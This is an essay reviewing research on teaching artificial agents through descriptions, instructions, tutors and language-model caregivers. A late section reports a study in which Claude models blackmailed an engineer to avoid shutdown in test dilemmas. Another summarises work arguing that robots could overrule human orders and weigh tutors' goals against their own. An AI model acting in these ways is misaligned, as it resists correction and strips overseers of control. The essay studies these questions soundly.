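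Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent that, like IMAGINE, used the sentences as goals from the start. It had a perfect reward function but did not invent goals. It never learned to stack blocks and completed only 3.0 random instructions in a row, compared with 14.9 for DECSTR. The paper reports 14,000 training episodes for this agent, while DECSTR needed over 1.2 million to master 95% of its arrangements. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, part of the gap is due to DECSTR's additional training.

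Here too, the partner helped with more than descriptions. After an initial period, it started 30% of episodes with blocks already stacked and 50% with a block already in the gripper. Without this help, DECSTR learned significantly less well.

### Free play, direct instruction and guided play

Sigaud and colleagues drew on this work in their plan for "teachable autotelic agents". They describe three ways children learn, taken from research on education. In direct instruction, a tutor sets the child's goals step by step. In free play, children discover things on their own. In guided play, they explore while a tutor steps in now and then to make this more productive. They liken agents that depend on human teaching signals to children in direct instruction, and autotelic agents to children in free play. They write that guided play had no counterpart in AI, although researchers believe it is the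 most effective of the three for children.

Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Help Me Explore*. Their agent, GANGSTR, can arrange five blocks in about 70,000 ways. In most episodes, it chooses a goal from the arrangements it has already discovered. In the others, a simulated tutor first proposes an arrangement at the edge of what the agent knows, such as a stack of three. If the agent succeeds, the tutor proposes one that is a single block move beyond it, such as a stack of four. If the agent fails at this second one, it remembers the pair of goals and later practises them without the tutor.

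Without a tutor, the agent never discovered stacks of four or five. With a tutor in only 0.2% of episodes, it mastered every type of arrangement in the test. Agents with a tutor in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than an agent with a tutor in every episode. Agents with a tutor in 0.2% of episodes struggled if they couldn't practise alone the goals they had failed. Methods that chose goals automatically, by uncertainty or learning progress, didn't match the agent that had a tutor in 0.2% of episodes.

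The tutor's proposals are instructions, because the tutor is asking the agent to make something true. They solve the problem of the father who can't describe his daughter climbing the stairs until she has climbed them, because a tutor can name a stack of four before the agent has built one. The research programme began with a preference for descriptions, but its results showed that a few well-chosen instructions took an agent further than it could get alone.

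The experiment has two important limits. GANGSTR uses no language, so the tutor gives each goal in the agent's own code of "close" and "above" relations. The tutor also has a complete map of the possible arrangements and a list of those the agent has discovered. A person would have to guess what the agent was nearly ready for, and poorly chosen proposals might well help much less.

### Language models in the caregiver's place

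Members of the Inria team set out a broader programme in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022). They call for "Vygotskian" agents, which turn their conversations with others into tools for their own thinking, as Vygotsky thought children do. Such an agent first uses what others tell it, for example by learning from descriptions to treat all red things alike. It then learns to produce such language for itself, including descriptions of its own behaviour, plans, explanations and new goals.

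IMAGINE does a little of both. Its reward function is in effect a model of what the caregiver would say, so it can stand in when the caregiver is away, and the agent makes new goals by swapping words. Much of the rest of the proposal was still a plan in 2022. Colas and colleagues add that descriptions pass on a culture's interests as well as its words. If a caregiver comments on objects and their colours, but never on how gracefully the agent moves, the agent sets itself goals about objects and colours.

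They suggested that large language models could supply some of this culture, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing. A year later, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the caregiver's role. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen. After each episode of 25 actions, the model reads the record and lists up to ten things the agent achieved and when it achieved them. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises goals from these lists. The model then starts proposing harder goals, breaking each into two to four steps that the agent has already managed. The model also judges whether the agent succeeded.

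The resulting goals go well beyond "grow red lion" and include slicing a yellow potato, hiding an object and using all three kinds of potato in one dish. IMAGINE could generate only slight variations on the descriptions it had received, and it needed a simulated human to get started. Colas and colleagues report that LMA3 mastered a wide range of skills without hand-written goals or rewards. People could still steer it by changing the 11 sample descriptions in the model's prompt from simple ones, such as roasting an onion, to more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time.

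LMA3 started every episode in exactly the same kitchen, so the researchers didn't test whether its skills would carry over to a different one. A single model described the attempts, set the goals and judged the results. If it wrongly counted an open fridge as tidying up, nothing in the system would probably correct the error. By contrast, the caregiver's descriptions in Playground were always true.

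Some of the team's later work shifted from descriptions to the social skills a child needs before it can benefit from them. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) introduces small grid worlds for testing whether agents can follow a pointing gesture, share attention with a partner or learn a task by watching someone else's part in it. IMAGINE needed none of these skills, because every sentence it received described what it had just done.

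Outside developmental AI, language models have made self-set goals easy to try. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on misaligned values in language-model agents, cites Auto-GPT and BabyAGI as open-source projects that aim to build agents that repeatedly generate goals and prompt themselves to act. Language models can already interpret most sentences, so they don't need a caregiver to teach them words, but they may still need help choosing goals worth pursuing. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks on a computer. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for square and perfect numbers. These are all stock programming exercises, and the researchers attribute their selection to the model's training data.

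### Goals that nobody wants

People want robots to do what they ask, and an agent that picks its own goals might ignore them or do something they would never have asked for. Sigaud and colleagues accept much of this objection, writing that an agent which decided everything alone, without regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They therefore propose a weaker kind of autonomy, in which the agent chooses its goals but teaching influences which goals it can represent and which it tends to pick.

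IMAGINE shows how hard this could be if the teacher only describes. Relabelling an accident seems riskier for an autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, than for an agent that waits for requests, since hardly anyone asks a robot to sweep plates onto the floor. If a caregiver truthfully told IMAGINE "you sweep plates onto the floor", it would delete the first word and add the rest to the goals it practises. It has no way to represent that a goal is achievable but bad. Not mentioning the plates would prevent this only until the agent combined other sentences into the same goal.

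The problem gets worse when agents invent their own goals. An agent that had heard "dry the cup", "dry the phone" and "wash the cup" would soon set itself the goal "wash the phone". Agents in Playground similarly brought food and water to the furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. They count this as useful exploration, and it does no harm in a simulation.

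Such an agent would not necessarily ignore requests. IMAGINE's policy acts on whatever sentence it receives, so an owner could let it choose goals during training and have it accept only requests afterwards, which would leave it no opportunity to refuse. Researchers already do roughly this when they let web agents explore to collect training data. The agent could still do damage while practising in a real kitchen.

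The problem arises when an agent has to keep learning while it serves people. GANGSTR always adopts the tutor's goal immediately. Sigaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic and want future agents to weigh the tutor's goals against their own, so that some agents would be more teachable than others, as some children are. That may be interesting in a model of child development, but it would be undesirable in a machine people use for work, such as a forklift. Nachkov and colleagues went further and allowed their agent to refine, modify or replace the task a user gave it.

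Their agent still followed detailed instructions reliably. It also responded sensibly when users asked it to favour more novel tasks, which is the kind of influence over goals that Sigaud and colleagues have in mind. But the agent didn't save this feedback to its long-term memory, so the effect soon wore off.

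## When a teacher should instruct and when a teacher should describe

Someone who wants a household robot to stop breaking plates can tell it what to do each time it clears the table, which is an instruction, or tell it once that broken plates are bad, which is a reward description. Sumers and colleagues found that the better choice in their mushroom task depends mainly on the horizon, the number of decisions the learner will make on its own after hearing the advice. Their model covers reward descriptions but not behaviour descriptions, so it is not evidence for or against the way Colas and colleagues taught IMAGINE.

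### Value now and value later

Every mushroom in the task has one of three colours and one of three textures, which makes nine kinds. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth 0. A mushroom's value is the sum of the two, so the best kind is spotted green, worth +3, and the worst is striped blue, worth −3. Each patch holds three different kinds, and the learner picks one mushroom from each patch it visits. The speaker can see only the first patch and gives one instruction or description before the learner picks anything.

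After hearing a description, a learner that takes words literally picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to e^(3v), where v is the value it expects from that mushroom. Once it has heard that green is worth +2, it is about 400 times as likely to pick a given green mushroom as one of another colour.

The speaker wants the learner to collect as much value as possible. The utility of an utterance is

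U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future,

where H is the horizon, U_present is the reward the learner can expect in the patch the speaker sees, and U_future is the average reward it can expect in a patch the speaker can't see. With H = 1, only the visible patch counts. With H = 10, it makes up a tenth of the total.

Suppose a learner would earn a reward of 2 in the visible patch and 0.3 in each later patch if given an instruction, but 1 in every patch if given a description.

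| Horizon | Utility of the instruction | Utility of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The speaker should instruct if the learner will make one or two decisions and describe if it will make three or more.

In the actual task, a learner told to take a mushroom worth r earns only r/4 on average in a later patch. The named kind appears in a third of patches. In the others, the learner picks at random from the remaining eight kinds, which are worth −r/8 on average because all nine values add up to zero. Even a learner told "Take the spotted green one" therefore earns just 0.75 per later patch. A learner told "Green is worth +2" earns nearly 1.3, because 76% of patches contain a green mushroom, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average.

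In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, an earlier version of the work that used only simulations, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found that speakers who could use either form chose only descriptions once the horizon exceeded two. Speakers also described different things depending on the horizon. In one example from the later paper, the best mushroom in the visible patch is a spotted red one. A speaker with a short horizon steers the learner towards it, and one with a longer horizon warns that blue is bad. At the longest horizons, the speaker says that green is good, although the patch has no green mushrooms.

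The crossover point depends on the number of options. With three mushrooms in a patch, naming one feature often picks out the best mushroom, so a description does almost as well as an instruction even at H = 1. With more mushrooms, several may share the good feature, but an instruction can still name exactly one. In simulations with larger patches, speakers therefore kept using instructions at longer horizons. A robot in a cluttered kitchen has far more than three options, which is a reason to expect instructions to remain useful at longer horizons there than in the mushroom task.

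### Working out how far advice reaches

The literal learner gets little from an instruction because it ignores why the speaker gave it. If a guide looks at a patch of three mushrooms and says "Take the spotted red one", that mushroom is probably better than the other two, which suggests something about the value of spots and of red. A learner can infer from the advice the values that would have led a sensible speaker to give it.

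This can go wrong if the learner misjudges the horizon. Suppose the speaker only cared about the visible patch, where the spotted red mushroom was the least bad option. A learner that assumes the advice was meant for many patches will conclude too much about red mushrooms in general. In the earlier simulations, a learner that assumed too long a horizon did worse than one that took the words literally.

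Sumers and colleagues therefore built a learner that infers the horizon and the values together:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w).

Here w is the list of feature values, s is the visible patch and u is the utterance. For every combination of values and horizon, the learner calculates how likely a speaker in that position would be to say u, then adds up the results over all horizons.

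Whether a speaker instructs or describes is a clue to the speaker's horizon. Suppose speakers with a horizon of 1 give instructions 70% of the time, speakers with a horizon of 4 do so 20% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. After hearing an instruction, the learner should be 78% confident that the speaker had the shorter horizon, and should generalise cautiously. After a description, it should be 73% confident that the speaker had the longer one.

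### Ninety-nine mushroom guides

To test the model, the researchers asked people to act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches but could see only the first. The guides chose their advice from menus with 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 2,772 utterances from 99 participants.

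The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. Only six guides used a single form throughout, three giving instructions and three giving descriptions. This fits the model well, but the guides had been taught the trade-off. They read in training that a tourist would choose at random if the named mushroom was missing, and that descriptions gave "general information". The experiment therefore shows that people can choose sensibly when they understand how the learner will use their words. An owner who doesn't know how a robot generalises may choose less well.

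The researchers then gave the guides' advice to several artificial learners. They measured how much each learner would earn in an average patch after hearing one utterance. They also let the learners keep learning from their own picks and recorded their regret, the value lost through poor picks.

| Learner | Reward per patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Hears no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes advice literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
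| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |

One piece of advice was enough to earn slightly over half of the 1.75 per patch that a perfect learner would earn. Inferring the horizon reduced regret by 21% compared with having no advice, but taking the advice literally was enough to achieve about three quarters of this reduction. Wrongly assuming a horizon of 4 did less harm with real guides than in the simulations, perhaps because many of the guides were thinking ahead.

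Inferring more than the literal meaning helped the learner only with instructions. It raised the reward from an average instruction by 0.42 per patch and lowered the reward from an average description by 0.07. The model predicts that speakers who care only about results will exaggerate, for instance by saying that spotted is worth +2 when it is worth +1. The guides almost always told the truth, so the learner lost a little by suspecting them of exaggeration.

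The mushroom task leaves out much of what makes teaching hard. Each pick is a single decision that doesn't affect the next patch, so a learner that knows the values knows what to do. In most tasks, knowing the values isn't enough. A beginner at chess who knows that only checkmate matters has a complete description of the reward but still can't play. An instruction may be more useful to a learner that plans badly, even at a long horizon.

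The learner in the model also understands every word from the start. "Spotted is worth +1" is useless to an agent that doesn't know what "spotted" means, but a description of behaviour can teach it the word. A teacher might therefore start by naming what the agent does and only later explain which outcomes are good. The model can't be used to work out when to switch, because its speaker talks once and never sees what the learner does with the advice.

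Another limitation is that all nine instructions are narrow. None is a general instruction such as "Never pick a blue mushroom", which would apply to every patch. A learner that obeyed it would do about as well as one that knew blue was worth −2. Descriptions therefore do better in this task partly because they are general, and instructions can be general too.

### What people say when they can type anything

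People teaching in their own words might use neither instructions nor descriptions. In an earlier experiment, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, paired 208 people into 104 teams, each with a teacher and a learner. Each team played ten rounds, with a new arrangement of coloured shapes each time. The learner steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds, collecting shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. The teacher could then type whatever they liked before the next round.

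A program sorted the teachers' messages into three forms, and a teacher could use more than one form in a round. Evaluations such as "Keep it up excellent" appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34% and imperatives in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to evaluations as the learner improved. When the learners did badly in the sixth round, descriptions became more common again.

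These "descriptions" are reward descriptions. The three-way scheme has no category for plain comments such as "You picked up two yellow circles". Teachers had little reason to make such comments, because a human learner has just seen what the robot collected and, unlike a one-year-old or an untrained agent, already knows the word "yellow".

The "imperatives" also differ from ordinary commands because they concern what the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better". Sumers and colleagues suggest that they were rare because it is harder to put the best route into words than to say which shapes are good. Timing probably mattered too, since teachers spoke only after the round was over and the next round had a different layout, so a command about where to go would have been out of date. In the horizon model, this means that the visible patch no longer counted and an utterance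 had only future value. The 6% figure doesn't show that people avoid commands when a learner is about to act.

The researchers also tested how much artificial learners could learn from each form. They gave the learners randomly chosen messages from the human games and measured their scores on 100 new layouts, as a percentage of the best possible score. The best learner averaged 58.2% from descriptions alone, 50.4% from evaluations and 31.7% from imperatives. People used evaluations most, although descriptions taught this learner more. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since "Good job" is quick to type and may be all that a learner who is already doing well needs.

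With live teachers, the same learner averaged 42.8% over ten rounds, close to the 44.3% achieved by human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. An agent can therefore learn a person's preferences fairly well from ordinary chat, at least when they concern a few colours and shapes.

### Comments on the last step and guidance for the next

A teacher who stays with the learner can comment on its last action and say what to do next. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this combination in four simulated settings: two household games, a game about delivering messages past enemies, and a robot arm. A program compared each of the agent's actions with what an expert program would have done, and used the comparison to produce a hindsight comment, such as "You seem to be heading away from the right route", and foresight guidance, such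 as "Pedal to open the recycling bin".

Agents trained without such language scored 37.95% on average. Training with both comments and guidance raised this to 47.81%, even though every message of a given type had the same wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the messages in many ways, the average rose to 57.95%. The combination generally beat comments or guidance alone. Agents trained on both also adapted faster to new tasks, doing about as well after five or ten examples as the others did after 20.

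The results support mixing descriptions and instructions, with some qualifications. Most of the comments judge the agent's action as well as describing it, so they give the agent some of the information a reward would. During the tests, GPT-4 also had access to the agent's actions and the expert's choices, and gave the agent further advice. Much of the improvement could therefore come from following good directions. The gain from training on varied wording may partly reflect the test conditions, since GPT-4 varied its wording there too, and agents trained on fixed phrases had never seen such variety.

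When Xi and colleagues tested agents without any feedback, those trained on the varied messages did about as well as agents trained without language, and in some settings better. They had evidently learned something lasting, but they did best when the teacher kept giving feedback, and their scores rose steadily as it became more frequent. The advice therefore succeeded in a different way from a description that lets the learner manage alone. It also made the agents more efficient mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because they didn't need it on the easiest tasks and it wasn't enough on the hardest.

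### Orders as evidence of what someone wants

Instructing and describing also differ in who makes the decisions. When a person gives the robot an instruction for every step, the person decides what it does. A mistaken instruction may spoil one step, but the person can correct course at the next. A reward description lets the robot act sensibly when nobody is there, but the robot must work out what the description implies. If someone tells a robot that spotted mushrooms are good and forgets the one poisonous spotted kind, the mistake affects every patch the robot visits until somebody notices.

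An agent can get some of the benefits of a description from instructions by treating them as evidence about what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step but can disobey it. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives a poor order. The probability that they order an action is proportional to e^(value/β), so they make more mistakes when β is larger.

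Suppose one mushroom is worth 3 and another 1, and β is 2. The person will order the better one 73% of the time, and a robot that always obeys will earn 2.46 on average. A robot that has worked out the person's preferences from earlier orders could always take the better mushroom and earn 3. Milli and colleagues call the difference, here 0.54, the autonomy advantage. They prove that if a robot has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences given all the orders so far, it never does worse in expectation than an obedient robot. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a poor order.

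The proof depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. An owner might avoid mushrooms growing beside a road because of the exhaust fumes. If the robot's model contains only colours and textures, the owner's orders will look like mistakes, and the robot will overrule them. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones, so it is safer to include too many features than too few.

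The paper also proposes a safeguard. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether each order, taken alone, could be the best choice under its model. If too many orders fail this test, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, ten orders were enough to remove much of the harm from missing features. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now.

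A robot can often interpret an order without overruling it. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS for a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and has mentioned only part of it. For each gem the person might want, it works out a joint plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say what the person said. It also considers where the person has walked. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given its remaining uncertainty about what the person wants.

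In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three, and the assistant fetches the one that fits the player's route. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so the assistant brings both. When the assistant can't tell which of two red doors the player means, it opens the one that leads to both gems the player might want.

Across 30 such problems, 97% of the help that CLIPS chose was correct, compared with 65% for the better of two assistants that took instructions literally. Plans with the literal assistants were also about 55% longer. In a simulated home, when a person has put out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", CLIPS gets three of each. But CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, which was feasible with four gems and wouldn't be in most real homes. It also can't ask which key the person meant, as a human helper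 might before guessing.

Bringing a second key goes beyond the instruction but doesn't contradict it. A learner in the mushroom task could avoid much of the conflict between obedience and inference in the same way, by taking the mushroom the guide names and using what it infers about the guide's preferences only in later patches, where it has no instruction. It would lose the chance to correct a bad instruction, but the guide would stay in control whenever they were there to give one.

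### Rules and the reasons for them

Companies that train language models face the same choice on a much larger scale. A language model will handle many conversations without its developers watching, so the horizon model implies that the developers should explain what matters instead of prescribing each response. They can also write general rules, which are instructions that apply to many situations.

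The mushroom task shows that a rule doesn't tell a learner how much each feature matters. Suppose a learner has the rules "Pick green mushrooms" and "Don't pick striped ones", and finds a patch with a striped green mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one. The rules conflict over the striped green mushroom. A learner that knows green is worth +2 and striped −1 can work out that the striped green mushroom is worth 1 and the solid red one 0, so it takes the striped green one. Nobody can put numbers on honesty or kindness, however, so a language model that learns about values has to judge how to weigh them.

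Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasons help in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The company had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a similar temptation, but the rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for declining. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3%.

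A smaller set of examples worked just as well, although it resembled the test less. In these examples, a user faces a moral dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The set contained 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about a tenth as many as the larger set. Training therefore carried over from advising someone else to the model's own conduct. We would hope for this from an explanation of values, and it is hard to get from a list of permitted actions.

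The experiment compares demonstrations with and without reasons, so it doesn't directly test rules against values. The examples may also have differed in overall quality. In one step, Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate rose to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the judgments in the advice as well as the explanations.

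Developers can teach a model values and still keep control. The researchers produced the best set of examples about temptation by prompting the model to object openly to rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans, so deference was one of the values in the prompt. A model that learns deference can still have reasons of its own, but its developers then depend on it to recognise which decisions to leave to people.

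*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It trained models to favour American products and certain cheeses, using one of three constitutions for each model. One gave bare rules, another presented the rules as assigned to the model, and the third justified them by their benefits to America. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, those with assigned rules mostly cited their constitution, and those given the America-based justification mostly cited outcomes for America. Those with bare rules mostly gave other reasons, such as how well a cheese melts.

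Two models can therefore recommend the same computer company but give different reasons for it. The difference would matter if, for example, buying from an American company reduced the number of American jobs. A model that acted on its stated reason would then drop the recommendation, while one that only followed the rule would keep it. But a model's stated reason may not be what drives its choice, so its developers would have to test such cases to find out.

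Teachers can't rely on the wording of a value to predict the effects of teaching it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45.

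Liu and colleagues cite research in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Two values can therefore seem unrelated and still affect each other in training. The models learned from examples, so this doesn't show that they would misunderstand a written explanation. But someone who teaches a model a value should watch how the model behaves in a wide range of situations, including ones that seem to have nothing to do with that value, before letting it act alone.

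## Whether the comparison with children holds for artificial agents

The last premise of the argument from parents is that what works for children also works for artificial agents. This premise is based on an analogy, so it depends on whether children and agents are alike in whatever makes descriptions useful.

The analogy is strongest for the teacher, who is a person in both cases. A parent watching a toddler and an owner watching a new robot cannot always predict what the learner will manage next, but both can describe what it has just done, even when it has failed to do what they wanted.

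Describing is also supposed to be easy for people without training. Nguyen and colleagues rate the effort a teacher needs to learn each kind of feedback as "highest" for demonstrations and "none" for descriptions. They reason that a demonstrator must learn the agent's controls, while a describer can use ordinary language. But the teacher in their experiments was a program, so the rating is an assumption about people.

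### How people teach robots

Demonstrating well is hard. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) compared simulated demonstrations that all completed the task but differed in path, timing or angle of contact. These differences lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. They then trained novices, using augmented reality to show them how to improve. When moving blocks, robots taught by these novices had a success rate 63 percentage points higher than robots taught by untrained people. Two months later, the trained group still taught new tasks better.

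A person can complete a task well without noticing that they are teaching it badly. People may also give accurate descriptions in words that nobody would use for a request.

Studies of novices teaching with language are encouraging, but they tested other kinds of sentence. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), five people with little experience of robots typed corrections, from which the system learned the preferences they intended. The participants could see the correct path next to the robot's on the screen, which an owner at home can't. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), users preferred giving feedback in words to choosing the better of two attempts, and rated it higher on every attribute, including time, although they had to type.

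People who can only give feedback often try to instruct anyway. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The participants could only send positive or negative messages with a mouse, about the whole scene or about one object, and the researchers told them these messages were feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object the robot had just used.

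This counts against the idea that people naturally wait for a learner to act and then comment. It isn't decisive, because the participants couldn't use words, and someone who could type a description might feel less need to misuse the feedback.

The participants also gave more feedback per action as training went on, some of them because they had realised it was helping. IMAGINE, by contrast, learned best when its caregiver spoke early in training. A human describer who needs signs of progress to stay motivated may say the least during that early period, when the agent still has the most to learn.

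A teacher's silence could also mislead an artificial agent. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts people's suggestions for teaching robots into five clusters. In one of them, the teacher watches without intervening, to encourage independence or to test what the robot has learned. IMAGINE would treat that silence as a sign that it had achieved nothing.

A robot's behavior is probably easiest to describe when it is already sensible. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) showed 50 students videos of a robot doing household-style tasks such as sorting and stacking, told them the robot was acting for a user, and asked how they would express that user's goal to a helper. This is a good way to collect descriptions worded as requests, but when a new robot waves its arm about, there is no goal to infer.

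### What a child gets from a sentence

Sigaud and colleagues list what children bring to being taught: their own goals, and the abilities to notice when someone is trying to teach them, learn by watching others and work out what a tutor wants. On this checklist, IMAGINE sets its own goals but has none of the other three abilities.

These abilities affect how much a child learns from a remark. In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which children watched an adult switch on a light with her head. If her arms had been covered, children who copied her used their hands, apparently because they understood why she hadn't used hers. If her arms had been free, they used their heads. A child who reasons like this can also wonder why her father said "You put the cup away" and conclude that he likes cups to be put away. IMAGINE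 would learn only that the sentence describes the scene. If children benefit from descriptions partly because they draw such conclusions, descriptions may help an artificial agent less.

Children also have needs that give them a reason to learn words, since a toddler who says "milk" may get some. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) recounts work by Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero, who gave a simulated robot hunger, thirst and curiosity. The robot produced made-up two-syllable words, and a caregiver's responses changed its needs, so it learned to associate sounds with needs and with the objects that satisfied them. According to *Less is More* (2025), learning depended on whether the caregiver's responses were related to what the robot did and how soon they came after it, which agrees with research on responsive parents. The finding about children carried over to this robot, but its designers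 had made it more like a child by giving it needs, whereas a household robot has no need of its own that learning the word "milk" would help satisfy.

Some differences between agents and children favour agents. An agent can store a whole trajectory exactly and train on it thousands of times, which a toddler cannot. Descriptions may therefore work well for agents because of relabelling, which has no close equivalent in children. They would then be worth using even if the comparison with children does not hold.

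### Why parents talk

Parents talk to their children to enjoy their company, keep order and hold their attention, as well as to teach them. The argument from parents is based only on the teaching. In the block-building research that Sigaud and colleagues draw on, most of the tutor's interventions served to keep the child motivated. A robot doesn't get bored with stacking blocks, so talk meant to motivate it would be of no use.

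Learners can pick up skills from behaviour that isn't meant to teach them. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues cite chimpanzee mothers, who crack nuts while their young watch and steal some. The young eventually learn to crack nuts themselves, but researchers disagree about whether the mothers are teaching. Parents, too, may describe things for reasons other than teaching, so how often they do it is weak evidence of whether describing is an effective way to teach.

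Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, separately tested several forms of feedback that occur together in real families. They trained small language models on speech to children from CHILDES, a large archive of children's conversations. For each form of feedback, they trained a second model to predict which of a child's utterances would prompt it, then used this prediction as a reward for the first model's sentences.

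The most useful kind of response reused the child's sentence structure, as when a mother answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too". Learning from it raised the estimated probability that a generated sentence was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points in models trained on a million words, and by 6.0 points in those trained on ten million. Requests for clarification, such as "what?", helped somewhat less. Warm responses lowered the probability by 3 to 4 points, and responses that stayed close to the child's meaning lowered it by 6 to 9. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form, so rewarding sentences that receive a reply close in meaning can also reward faulty ones.

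None of the rewards consistently improved the models' scores on standard grammar tests, so the models may have learned to produce safer sentences without learning new rules. The experiment also tested speaking, whereas a language-conditioned agent has to act. Still, it shows that a parental habit can help a machine learn one thing and hinder it in learning another, even if parents intend neither effect.

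Teaching a language and teaching a task may also call for different methods. Thomaz and colleagues, whose group included the child-language researcher Elena Lieven, write that children learn language from immersion in examples, not from explicit instruction. Yet they expect, but don't show, that people will most often use explicit instruction to teach tasks to artificial agents. Lieven also helped count the sentence types in mothers' speech, but the group's chapter doesn't treat the way children learn to talk as a model for teaching a robot its job.

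### Caregivers who never get tired

Real teachers are less accurate and less patient than IMAGINE's simulated caregiver. In the coloured-shapes game that Sumers and colleagues ran, some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages, and some learners ignored good advice until their teachers became frustrated.

Language models can imitate parents talking with children, but the conversations they write are tidier than real ones. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared real conversations with ones that GPT-4 had written for TinyDialogues, a training set for small language models. The vocabulary was similar, but 31% to 46% of utterances in the real conversations were fragments, compared with under 5% in the synthetic ones at every age except two. Sentences with two or more predicates made up 9% to 27% of real utterances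 and 51% to 83% of synthetic ones. Neighbouring turns were also much closer in meaning in the synthetic conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.49 in the synthetic conversations with two-year-olds and 0.30 in the real ones with toddlers.

An agent that learns from a simulated caregiver shows that clean, complete descriptions can teach, but not that the agent could learn from a parent who says "Oh! Not the... yes, in there." Future simulations could use messier speech, since Bunzeck and Padovani report from a pilot study that a small model can come close to the statistics of real conversation after moderate fine-tuning on real dialogues.

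A model may learn more from real replies than from generated ones. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on ten million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The model correctly told a child's real reply from a random one 64.3% of the time. Further training on real replies raised this to 68.4%, while training on replies written by a larger model raised it only to 64.9%. Part of the gap may arise because the real replies were the same length as the random ones they were paired with in training, as in the test, while the larger model's replies were not.

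### Agents that already know the words

IMAGINE started without any language, as an infant does, but most agents today start from models trained on enormous amounts of text, and often images. These agents can interpret words like "blue" and "key" before anyone comments on their behaviour.

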